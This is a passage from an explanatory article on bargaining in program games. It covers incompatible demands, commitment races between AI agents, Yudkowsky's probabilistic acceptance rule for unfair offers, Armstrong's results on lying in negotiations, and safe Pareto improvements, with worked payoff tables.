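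Some failures happen only because a program checks for an exact split. If a proposer is content with $3 of the $10 and its program aims to offer $7, a responder's program that agrees only to 5-5 will refuse. A simple fix is for the responder's program to accept any offer of $5 or more if it can prove that the proposer's program will make one. The responder then gets $7. This doesn't help when the proposer's program aims to keep $7, because the two parties want $12 in total and only $10 is available.

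## Incompatible demands

A proposer's program that demands $7 and a responder's program that demands $5 would reach a deal if either adjusted its demand to fit the other's. But a party that adjusts gives the other a reason to ask for more, so each may prefer to fix its demand and let the other adjust.

A demand here means the least a party will settle for. The responder's demand is its acceptance threshold. A proposer that never offers more than $1 demands $9.

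### Why a party might ignore what it reads

The argument that readable parties can end up with nothing goes as follows:

1. A visible, fixed demand moves a party that responds to it. If a responder cannot accept less than $9, a proposer that reads this and cares only about money offers $9, as in the one-sided case.
2. A party that responds to demands therefore invites them. Anyone who expects a proposer to give way to fixed demands has a reason to send it a program with a large one.
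3. So each party would like the other to read its demand, but would not like its own demand to depend on what it reads.
4. If both parties arrange this, nothing makes their demands fit together. If the demands add up to more than $10, both parties get nothing.

The first step assumes that the two parties can deal only with each other. Among the pirates, by contrast, A could ignore an expensive voter and buy a cheaper vote. The third step holds even if nobody hides anything, because a party with complete access to the other's code can still submit a program that doesn't use it. The last step shows only that breakdown is possible. How likely it is depends on what the parties expect of each other.

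Suppose one party thinks that the other will, with probability q, give way to any demand, and will otherwise hold out for $5. Demanding $5 gets $5 in both cases. Demanding $9 gets $9 if the other gives way and nothing if it holds out, for an average of 9q dollars. The larger demand is better when 9q is more than 5, so q must be above 5/9, or about 56 percent. Demanding $6, $7 or $8 has no advantage over demanding $9, because a party that holds out for $5 refuses those demands too.

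If q is 0.6, demanding $9 yields $5.40 on average. But if both parties estimate q at 0.6, both demand $9, the demands add up to $18, and both get nothing. Each party calculated correctly but was wrong about the other. Both would have preferred an even split, but a demand can be the best bet when a party makes it and still turn out badly for everyone. This distinction is central to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*.

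More accurate estimates would not necessarily help. Suppose that each party can only demand $9 or give way, and that two parties that both give way split the money evenly. One party's payoffs are then:

| | Other demands $9 | Other gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Demand $9 | $0 | $9 |
| Give way | $1 | $5 |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one party demands $9 and the other gives way, but nothing in the game determines which party gives way. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each demands $9 with probability 4/5. Demanding $9 then averages 9 × 1/5 = $1.80, and giving way averages 1 × 4/5 + 5 × 1/5, which is also $1.80. Each party correctly estimates how likely the other is to give way, yet they still end up with nothing 64 percent of the time.

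### The Scheduling Game

A party might try to gain from a large demand without risking conflict, by using a program that makes the demand but gives way if the other program will not. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) explains why this may not work, using an example called the Scheduling Game. Two people have AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Each person has a different favourite slot, and both would rather meet in the third slot than not meet. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

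| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 can submit a fixed program that always chooses Slot 1. It can also submit a conditional program that chooses Slot 2 if the other program's code is "always Slot 2", and otherwise chooses Slot 1. Player 2's two programs are the same with the slots reversed. When the programs run, the payoffs are:

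| | Player 2: conditional | Player 2: fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: conditional | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1: fixed | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The conditional program is attractive because it takes its owner's favourite slot if the other program yields, and it avoids a clash with the fixed program. DiGiovanni and colleagues suppose that each player therefore thinks the other is likely to submit it. But the best reply to the conditional program is the fixed one, which gets 3. So both players submit fixed programs, one assistant chooses Slot 1 and the other chooses Slot 2, and the meeting doesn't take place.

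If player 1 thinks that player 2's program is conditional with probability q and otherwise fixed, the fixed program gives player 1 an average of 3q and the conditional program gives 1 − q. The fixed program is better when q is above 1/4, so player 1 can prefer it even if player 2's program is probably fixed too. Two conditional programs do no better than two fixed ones, because each yields only if it finds the fixed code in the other.

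DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the failed meeting as a subjective equilibrium. Let βᵢ be party i's beliefs, meaning the probability it gives to each program that the other party might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each party's program pᵢ maximises

Σ βᵢ(pⱼ) · Uᵢ(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where the sum is over the other party's possible programs pⱼ. In other words, each party does the best it can by its own beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong. A program equilibrium rules out the failed meeting, because player 1 would gain by switching to the conditional program once player 2's program is fixed. A subjective equilibrium allows it because player 1 expected something else.

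DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is weak, and it allows a great deal if a party's beliefs are odd enough. It suits a program game because the programs are read too late to correct a party's beliefs, and a fixed program has no instructions for using what it reads. If one party could see the other's finished program before submitting its own, the other party would gain by finishing first.

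### From crossed letters to commitment races

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same trap in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The bet works like the responder's penalty contract in the $10 game, because a seller who sees it can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

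Schelling then imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer final, so whoever says it first wins. But if the parties bargain by letter and the oath takes effect when the writer signs, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them with promises that cannot both be kept. Schelling notes that being out of reach can be an advantage, as long as the other side knows it. A party that receives no letters cannot be deterred from committing by reading that the other side already has.

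Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) developed Schelling's idea into a mathematical model. Two parties make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) summarises the main result, which is that disagreement can happen, and that every equilibrium includes some chance of it if large losses are unlikely. Weak commitments have this effect because a party that expects the other to lose little by backing down has more reason to demand a lot.

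Reading each other's procedures could remove the secrecy in Crawford's model, because each party could see what the other would lose by backing down. Chlaß and Miettinen point out that when both sides know these losses and can choose whether to back down, models typically predict agreement, and commitments affect only how much each side gets. A fixed program is different because it cannot back down.

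Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found that conflict can arise even when neither party's costs are private. In their model, trying to commit costs a small amount and succeeds with a known probability s. If s is less than 1, repeatedly removing any option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other party does leaves only one outcome, in which both parties try to commit to aggressive demands. With probability s², both succeed and there is no deal.

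A simplified version of the $10 game shows why. Suppose that s is one half, that a party without a commitment takes whatever the other leaves, and that two parties without commitments split the money evenly.

| | Other tries to commit to $9 | Other stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Try to commit to $9 | $3.75 on average | $7 on average |
| Stay flexible | $3 on average | $5 |

Trying to commit is better in both columns as long as it costs less than 75 cents. Both parties therefore try, and a quarter of the time they lose the whole $10. A party could also try to commit to $5, but this never earns it more than staying flexible, so any cost rules it out. More generally, *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2010) explains that a firmly committed opponent leaves a party very little, so even a small chance that the opponent's commitment fails makes it worth gambling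 on being the only one to succeed.

Incompatible demands cause delay rather than a permanent loss when commitments wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the negotiators start with incompatible offers and agree when one of their commitments lapses. In a program game that the parties play only once, a fixed demand never lapses, so the loss is permanent.

The danger also depends on what each party can do after the commitments become visible. In Miettinen and Perea's model, both parties know who will propose, and each can commit to a minimum share before the offer is made. The proposer does best to make no commitment and offer exactly the share the responder has committed to. In a one-round game, the parties always agree, and the responder gets everything beyond what the proposer would get without a deal. Committing gains the proposer nothing because the responder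 sets its own commitment without seeing the proposer's. In a program game, the proposer has a reason to commit, since the responder's program can read the proposer's code and lower its threshold in response.

People seem to avoid the trap by settling on an even split. In one version of their experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen let both sides commit at the same time, and responders kept even closer to half than when only they could commit. Proposers also committed to about half, although in theory they had no reason to commit at all, and by the later rounds the pairs wasted almost nothing. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which telling responders about the proposer's commitment didn't change what responders committed to. This fits the idea that people avoid basing their demands on what they read, but they may only be demanding a share they consider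 fair.

AI systems may disagree about what share each should get, and some could make binding commitments by changing their own code. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they make threats that they expect to work and usually give in to credible threats that others have already made. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

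Each agent learns about the other at its own pace, and gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent can therefore lose this race by studying the other too early, even if it acts first by the clock. Kokotajlo adds that the agents would all be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. He is not certain that this is a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

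### Whether capable agents would reason alike

One reply is that very capable agents would all find the best way to bargain, and so would arrive at compatible demands.

Two parties can reason identically and still make incompatible demands, as in the earlier example, where both estimated q at 0.6 and lost everything. To avoid that outcome, besides reasoning identically, each would have to know that the other's demand was bound to match its own. A party that knew this would see that demanding $9 gets nothing and demanding $5 gets $5, so it would demand $5.

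*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives several reasons to doubt that agents would be similar enough to avoid making incompatible demands. They may have to bargain before they become extremely capable, especially if they are racing to commit. Two agents that follow the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. The best way to bargain is also unclear, because it depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

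Suppose one agent has learned to bargain in a population where 70 percent of parties give way and the rest hold out for $5. It learns to demand $9, which averages $6.30 there. Another agent comes from a population where only 20 percent give way. Demanding $9 averages $1.80 there, so it learns to demand $5. Both have learned the right lesson from their experience, but if they meet, their demands total $14 and they get nothing.

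Unfair demands are riskier than fair ones because a narrower range of agents accepts them, so the same essay does not predict that extreme demands will be common. It concludes only that nobody should be confident that agents with very different values will all judge the risk too great.

### Updateless agents

Another reply is that updateless agents, such as the logical reasoner described earlier, don't need to commit early, because their observations don't affect which policy they choose. Such an agent can apparently read the other party's code and think carefully before acting, without being pressured into concessions by what it has read.

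Updatelessness does help with one kind of mistake. An agent might commit to a demand that conflicts with the other's only because it had not yet thought of an impartial division that both would accept. An updateless agent can still adopt that division if it thinks of it later. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, even this requires two large assumptions, that the agent can follow an updateless procedure when it has to decide and that it can convince others that it will.

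Demands can clash when both agents are updateless. Each avoids letting its policy depend on the other's demand, since that would weaken its bargaining position, so they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each makes the 5/9 calculation using the value of q it started with, and if both values are above 5/9, both demand $9. The agents can see the clash when they later read each other's code, but this doesn't resolve it, because each has chosen to ignore that information. They may also start with different values of q, so they can't count on reaching the same answer.

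The same problem produces a stalemate between two logical decision theorists in the $10 game. As in the one-sided cases, the responder does best to refuse everything below $9 if the proposer will adapt to a fixed policy, and the proposer does best to offer $1 no matter what if the responder will adapt. If each party fixes its policy on the assumption that the other will adapt, neither adapts, and the responder rejects the proposer's $1 offer.

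The proposer could avoid this by offering $9 to any responder that insists on $9, but then every responder would have a reason to insist on $9. The rule "do what you would have committed to in advance" doesn't resolve the conflict either, because both parties can follow it and it doesn't determine which of them counts as having committed first.

An agent also has to choose when to become updateless, which Kokotajlo compares to making a whole set of commitments at once. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it must decide how long to think about game theory and other agents before it stops letting what it learns about them affect its policy. If it stops early, it may be stuck with a bad policy, but if it waits, it may learn of another agent's commitment and then have reason to give in to it.

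### Refusing to reward a commitment

A party can also make exploitation unprofitable by refusing to go along with it. If a proposer never offers $9 to a responder that has committed to demanding $9, the responder gains nothing by committing, and has no reason to do so if it foresees the refusal.

Whether the refusal is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents such demands. A party that gives in to a demand for $9 gets $1. Suppose refusing leads the other party to ask for $5 instead with probability d, and otherwise leaves both with nothing. Refusing then yields 5d dollars on average, so it is better than giving in if d is above 1/5.

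The probability d may be low even if the other party is intelligent, because that party might already have fixed its demand or might be unable to tell in advance whom it will meet. In the second case, demanding $9 remains profitable unless at least 4/9 of the parties it could meet refuse. One party that refuses on its own bears the cost of refusing but does not discourage the demand.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* replies that a party which refuses to be exploited expects the other to adjust but avoids adjusting itself. The other party may be doing the same. It may have made an unconditional demand because it concluded that many agents comply with such demands. The refusing party then denies the other any gain, but still loses the dollar it could have had.

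Two parties can also clash when neither is trying to exploit the other, because they may disagree about what exploitation is. Kokotajlo gives the example of two agents that both punish bullying, but one defines it by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get.

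In the ordinary $10 game, both standards give an even split. But suppose that a rule prevents the proposer from keeping more than $6, and that the parties can divide the money to the cent. The Nash solution is still $5 each, because no other division gives a larger product. The proposer can now get at most $6, while the responder can still get up to $10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party 62.5 percent of their maximum, which is $3.75 for the proposer and $6.25 for the responder. If the proposer insists on the Nash solution and the responder insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands total $11.25, which is $1.25 more than is available, and they both get nothing.

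*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could easily resist this kind of pressure by not simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. If both agents do that, each chooses its demand without knowing the other's. Within days, its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew to the narrower claim that the proposed solution might still prevent disaster when both sides race to commit and their demands overlap only slightly.

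## Rejecting unfair offers with a set probability

A responder that refuses every offer it considers unfair gets nothing when the proposer's idea of fairness differs from its own by a single cent, but accepting unfair offers gives proposers a reason to make them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop logical decision theory, proposed that the responder accept some unfair offers at random, often enough to save much of the money but not often enough for proposers to gain by making them.

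### The acceptance rule

Suppose the responder in the $10 game thinks that $5 is fair. It accepts every offer of $5 or more, and it accepts a lower offer of x dollars with a probability slightly below

5/(10 − x).

The proposer keeps 10 − x dollars if the responder accepts. At exactly this probability, any low offer would earn the proposer $5 on average, the same as offering $5. A slightly lower probability therefore turns every low offer into a small loss. Arbital uses

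p = (5/(10 − x))^1.01,

which gives the proposer an average of 5 × (5/(10 − x))^0.01 dollars. That amount falls slowly as the offer falls.

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

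The responder's average falls much faster than the proposer's, but the rule only has to make $5 the best offer for a proposer who reads the policy. The responder never refuses that offer. If the responder considers some other amount f fair, the limit becomes (10 − f)/(10 − x).

The proposer must be able to read these probabilities but not predict the random draw. If it could predict the draw, it could offer $1 whenever the responder was about to accept $1.

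A proposer can treat excessive demands in the same way. In the one-sided case, a selfish proposer that read that the responder would accept no less than $9 gave in and kept $1. Under the matching rule, it offers $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise makes an offer that the responder refuses. If that probability is 55 percent, the responder averages $4.95, which is less than the $5 it could get by accepting an even split. The proposer averages 55 cents. Giving in every time would earn it 45 cents more from this responder but would give other responders a reason to demand $9.

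The matching rule applies even if the responder is a simple program that can't react to anything, because someone may have chosen it to avoid making concessions. If proposers made an exception for simple programs, responders would submit them. A farmer has no similar reason to turn down a poor harvest, since nobody designed the field to extract a concession.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

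The rule grew out of a more general principle that Yudkowsky suggested in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one. In his example, two players in a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose the first player considers 12 each fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. They could settle for 10 points for the first and 11 for the second. The first then gets less than the 11 it would get under the second's standard, and the second gets less than the 12 it would get under the first's. Neither gains from its own view of fairness, but both get more than 8. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes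 in which it does not feel exploited.

In the $10 game, the acceptance rule reaches similar outcomes by accepting unfair offers with a set probability. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer thinks the responder should get only $4. A proposer interested only in its own average payoff would still offer $5, because offering $4 earns it a cent less. But if it also refuses to reward demands it considers excessive, it may offer $4. The responder accepts that offer about 83 percent of the time, so the two lose an average of $1.68 between them. If the responder instead rejected every offer below $5, they would lose the whole $10.

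In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each party what the other considers its fair share. Here, the proposer would average $5 and the responder $4. They could do this with a shared lottery that picks an even split 40 percent of the time, a 6-4 split 50 percent of the time and no deal 10 percent of the time. The average loss is $1, the amount by which their claims exceed $10.

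The table shows the average loss if the responder considers $5 fair and offers can be in cents.

| Offer the proposer considers fair | Loss with a firm $5 threshold | Loss with the acceptance rule | Loss with Armstrong's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | $10.00 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| $4.50 | $10.00 | $0.92 | $0.50 |
| $4.00 | $10.00 | $1.68 | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | $10.00 | $2.88 | $2.00 |

Another reader pointed out that in Armstrong's version, each party's stated view of fairness affects only the other's payoff, so a party can lower the other's payoff without lowering its own. This reader imagined agents that minimize the other party's payoff whenever their own is unaffected, and called them pirates after the pirate game. Yudkowsky's version gives even these agents a small reason not to exaggerate their claims.

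### Why removing the incentive costs money

Suppose two parties each say what split of $10 they consider fair, and a procedure always divides the whole $10 between them. If a party's answer can change its own share, it does best to give whichever answer brings it the most money, even if it considers a different split fair. The procedure can remove this incentive only by making the split independent of their answers. Yudkowsky's rule takes the answers into account but sometimes wastes the money when the claims conflict, so that a larger claim doesn't bring the claimant more.

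According to Arbital, the rule was partly inspired by Armstrong's proof about a related kind of dishonesty, in which a party misstates how much it values each outcome. In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong considers procedures that take two parties' stated values and choose an outcome or a lottery between outcomes. He assumes that the choice is always Pareto-efficient by the stated values, and that a symmetric problem always gets a symmetric solution. He then constructs two cases that give the procedure identical inputs once one party has lied. In each pair of numbers, the first is party 1's value.

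| Option | True values, first case | True values, second case | Stated values in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both parties are honest, the procedure has to choose B in the first case, which gives them 0.95 each, and E in the second, which gives them 0.55 each. But if party 2 lies about B in the first case, and party 1 lies about B and D in the second, the procedure receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must make the same choice.

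By those numbers, D and E are not efficient, because a lottery between A and B can give both parties more. If the procedure gives any weight to A, party 2 gains by lying in the first case, because A and B are really worth 1 and 0.95 to it. If the procedure gives no weight to A, it must choose B, C or a lottery between them, and party 1 gains by lying in the second case, because B and C are really worth 0.6 and 1 to it.

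The gains from lying can be large. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, a liar who knows the other party's preferences can obtain any single outcome that both really prefer to no deal (Armstrong 2013, *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*). The liar does this by claiming to prefer no deal to every other deal. If both parties lie in this way, they usually end up with no deal.

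Tossing a coin and letting the winner choose removes the reason to lie, but it is very inefficient. In the first case, the winner would choose A or C, and each party would average 0.5 instead of 0.95. Armstrong stresses in *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* that inefficient procedures can be just as easy to exploit as efficient ones, so inefficiency alone doesn't remove the reason to lie. One of his remedies is to inspect the other party's code to find out what it values. This would expose a false statement, but it wouldn't help if the program's owner had deliberately built it to value the wrong things.

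### Fair shares in different currencies

An even split is easy to define in money. Arbital suggests $5 because it is the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Two parties who can gain nothing without each other therefore each get half of the gain. In Arbital's example, a used car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer, so the fair price would be $6,500. If the buyer offers $5,300, the buyer would gain $2,700 instead of $1,500, so the seller should accept with a probability slightly below 1,500/2,700, or 5/9.

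If one party gains time and the other gains money, the two gains have no obvious exchange rate. Yudkowsky leaves this problem open and assumes that the parties already have some way of finding a fair outcome. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can both find one without an exchange rate, but they may give different answers. Suppose a laboratory wants computing time, a charity wants money, and both get nothing unless they agree on one of three contracts.

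| Contract | Laboratory gets | Charity gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | $0 |
| 2 | 75 hours | $5,000 |
| 3 | 0 hours | $10,000 |

They can also choose between contracts by lottery, and each cares only about the average amount it gets. The Nash solution is contract 2, because 75 × 5,000 is the largest product they can reach, even with lotteries. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a lottery that picks contract 2 with probability 80 percent and contract 3 with probability 20 percent. It gives the laboratory an average of 60 hours and the charity an average of $6,000, each 60 percent of the most that party could get. Counting the time in minutes or the money in cents would change neither solution.

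If the laboratory insists on the Nash solution and the charity considers the other solution fair, the charity can apply the acceptance rule and accept contract 2 with a probability slightly below 80 percent (60/75). The laboratory then averages just under 60 hours and the charity just under $4,000.

The rule works with any standard of fairness and doesn't determine which one is right. If both parties in the $10 game thought the responder's fair share was $2, the same kind of rule would support an 8-2 split.

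### How steep the penalty should be

With an exponent of 1.01, low offers earn the proposer only slightly less than a fair offer. This is enough to deter them if the proposer knows that the responder follows the rule. Suppose, however, that some responders accept anything and the proposer can't tell which ones. Offering $1 earns $9 from those responders and an average of $4.97 from the others. If just one responder in a hundred accepts anything, the overall average is above the $5 that a fair offer earns.

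This is why the discussion under Yudkowsky's post calls for a penalty steep enough to outweigh the gains from a few exploitable agents. With an exponent of 2, the responder would accept $1 only 31 percent of the time, and low offers would become profitable only if about 36 percent of responders accepted anything. But a proposer who honestly considered $4 fair would be refused 31 percent of the time instead of 17 percent.

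The penalty is also weaker when the proposer can try again. With the original exponent, a proposer who can repeat a refused $1 offer once has an 80 percent chance of getting it accepted and averages about $7.20. Yudkowsky therefore says that a party must account for the other's outside opportunities when it works out how often to refuse.

### Comparison with human responders

People are also less likely to accept lower offers, but their acceptance rates drop much faster than the rule requires. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, showed 306 students at a California university 20 divisions of $10, with four offers at each amount from $1 to $5. The students believed that the offers came from earlier participants and that the researchers would pay some students, chosen at random, according to their decisions.

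| Offer | Students who accepted | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average against students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 62% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 55% | $1.80 |

The students were close to the rule at $4, where the proposer lost only 6 cents compared with offering $5, but at $3 the proposer lost $1.65. Rejecting low offers more often than the rule requires might make sense for people who can't show their policy to the proposer, since proposers may otherwise gamble on meeting someone who accepts anything.

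The students probably weren't randomizing, though. If each had accepted each $3 offer independently with probability 45 percent, their individual acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.25. The actual standard deviation was 0.42, which suggests that many students accepted most of these offers while many others refused most of them. A proposer facing an unknown student has the same average payoff whether students randomize or differ in this way.

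Acceptance rates also depend on how researchers present the offers. In Calvillo and Burgeno's first study, 54 percent of students accepted a single offer of $2, twice the rate in the second study. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011) reports rates from a larger sample of about 400 people, who accepted 98 percent of even splits, 45 percent of 7-3 splits, 17 percent of 8-2 splits and 11 percent of 9-1 splits.

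In both papers, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers accepted more unfair offers, although the correlations were weak. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026), a research review, also links reflective thinking with acceptance. People are therefore unlikely to refuse low offers because they have worked out something like Yudkowsky's rule, but they could have acquired a similar habit through experience or evolution.

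### Extending the rule to threats

The same calculation applies when refusing a demand does more harm than losing a deal. Let F be what the other party would get from a fair outcome, G what it gets if its demand succeeds, and D what it gets if its demand fails. Giving in with probability p earns the other party an average of pG + (1 − p)D, which is less than F if

p < (F − D)/(G − D).

D is zero in the $10 game, but not in Arbital's example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gets $6 every three rounds from full cooperation and $3 from constant defection. If that player insists on an arrangement worth $7 to it, the limit is 3/4, and Arbital suggests agreeing with 74 percent probability.

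The limit can be very high when a clash would hurt both sides. Suppose two drivers playing Chicken lose 100 points each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains anything. A fair coin toss to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2 points. If one driver commits to going straight, the limit on the other's probability of swerving is (2 + 100)/(5 + 100), or just over 97 percent. By swerving 97 percent of the time, the second driver holds the first to an average of 1.85 points, less than the coin toss would give. The second driver averages about −4 points, compared with −100 from never swerving.

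The limit can be much lower for blackmail. In another of Arbital's scenarios, an automatic mechanism will publish a secret that harms both parties unless the victim pays 10 bitcoins. The fair outcome is no blackmail, so F is zero. If publication would hurt the blackmailer as much as losing 10 bitcoins, the victim should pay with a probability below one half. If publication wouldn't hurt the blackmailer, or the blackmailer can call off the threat without losing anything, the limit is zero and the victim should never pay. Refusing is also the safe choice when the victim doesn't know how much the blackmailer would lose. Arbital itself describes an agent that never gives in to blackmail.

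The formula doesn't include the victim's losses, so a driver who follows the rule will crash 3 percent of the time if the other party carries on regardless, however terrible a crash would be.

### Parties that do not respond to the policy

DiGiovanni, who later co-wrote the paper on the Scheduling Game, makes a broader objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that a policy of fair demands and proportionate refusals solves bargaining only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the agents that don't adopt it choose their best reply to it. This holds even if all agents that aim for a symmetric outcome would pick the same one.

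He doubts both conditions because capable agents may not reason alike, and some may fix their demands without regard to anyone else's policy. The acceptance rule gives an agent with fixed demands little reason to offer more. A proposer that always offers $1 averages only 3 cents less than it would by offering $5. The responder averages 55 cents instead of the dollar it could have had, and 45 percent of the time both get nothing.

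The best reply to DiGiovanni is that the policy can be worth adopting even if it doesn't end all conflict. Suppose a fraction h of proposers always offer $1, and the rest read the responder's policy and make their most profitable offer. A responder who accepts everything gets $1 from every proposer. A responder who follows the policy averages 0.55h + 5(1 − h) dollars, which is more than $1 if h is below about 90 percent.

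But the same proposers would give a responder even more if it demanded $9. The matching rule discourages that demand by meeting it only 55 percent of the time, for an average of $4.95. If the other responsive proposers give in, about 99 percent of all responsive proposers must follow the rule before a responder does better by asking for $5. If those following the rule always refused the demand instead, the 4/9 calculated earlier would be enough, but outright refusal would again leave parties with nothing when their ideas of fairness differ by a cent.

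## Renegotiation and the minimum it guarantees

Under the acceptance rule, two parties with incompatible demands still risk getting nothing. Another approach leaves their demands unchanged but reduces what they lose when those demands conflict. If a change leaves both parties at least as well off no matter what they were going to demand, they can adopt it without first agreeing on what is fair.

### New instructions for delegates

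Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send its army to claim the desert, or make no claim and use the army only for defense. If both armies claim the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. A country could also have no army and either send only its leader to claim the desert or make no claim. If both countries send only their leaders, there is no war. But an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so having an army is better whatever the other country does.

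Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Both commissions might decide to send the army, and the parliaments can't say how likely that is. They can still protect themselves by changing the commissions' instructions. Under the new instructions, each commission must choose between sending its leader and making no claim, and must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The new instructions apply only if both countries give them.

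The commissions now face the same problem as before with different labels. If both would have sent armies, both now send leaders, and there is no war. If one would have given up the desert, it still does. This reasoning needs two assumptions. Delegates must never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and they must play two games alike if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of each side's payoffs. Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the changed game, Π(Γ) the outcome that the delegates reach in Γ, and u the countries' payoffs. The change is safe if

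u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for both countries with certainty. The parliaments don't need to know how the delegates choose among equilibria, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider a problem that probably has no solution.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe a game of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 eight points and player 2 none. Player 2 does better by swerving, so it never concedes. Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and then act according to what they wrote.

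| Player 1 and player 2 write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | New payoffs | What they have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

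Every new payoff is 2.5 plus half the old one, so the players have no reason to write anything but what they would have played. Whatever they write, neither does worse than before, and at least one does better.

This method can't help in the $10 game. All nine splits are Pareto-efficient, so a safe change has to leave them as they are. The method multiplies a party's payoffs by one number and adds another, and if such a change leaves two different amounts as they are, it leaves every amount as it is. The payoff from a failed deal therefore stays at zero. The Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants fail to agree on a meeting time, has the same problem because it has two efficient outcomes. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach, the players can often avoid this problem by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the outcome.

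### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a different method, which changes only the wasteful outcomes. Each party starts with the program it would have submitted anyway, called its default program, and puts it inside a larger one:

```
if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
    work out what the two default programs would do against each other
    if both programs name the same improvement on that result:
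        play this program's part in the improvement
    otherwise:
        play this program's part in the default result
otherwise:
    do what the default program would do
```

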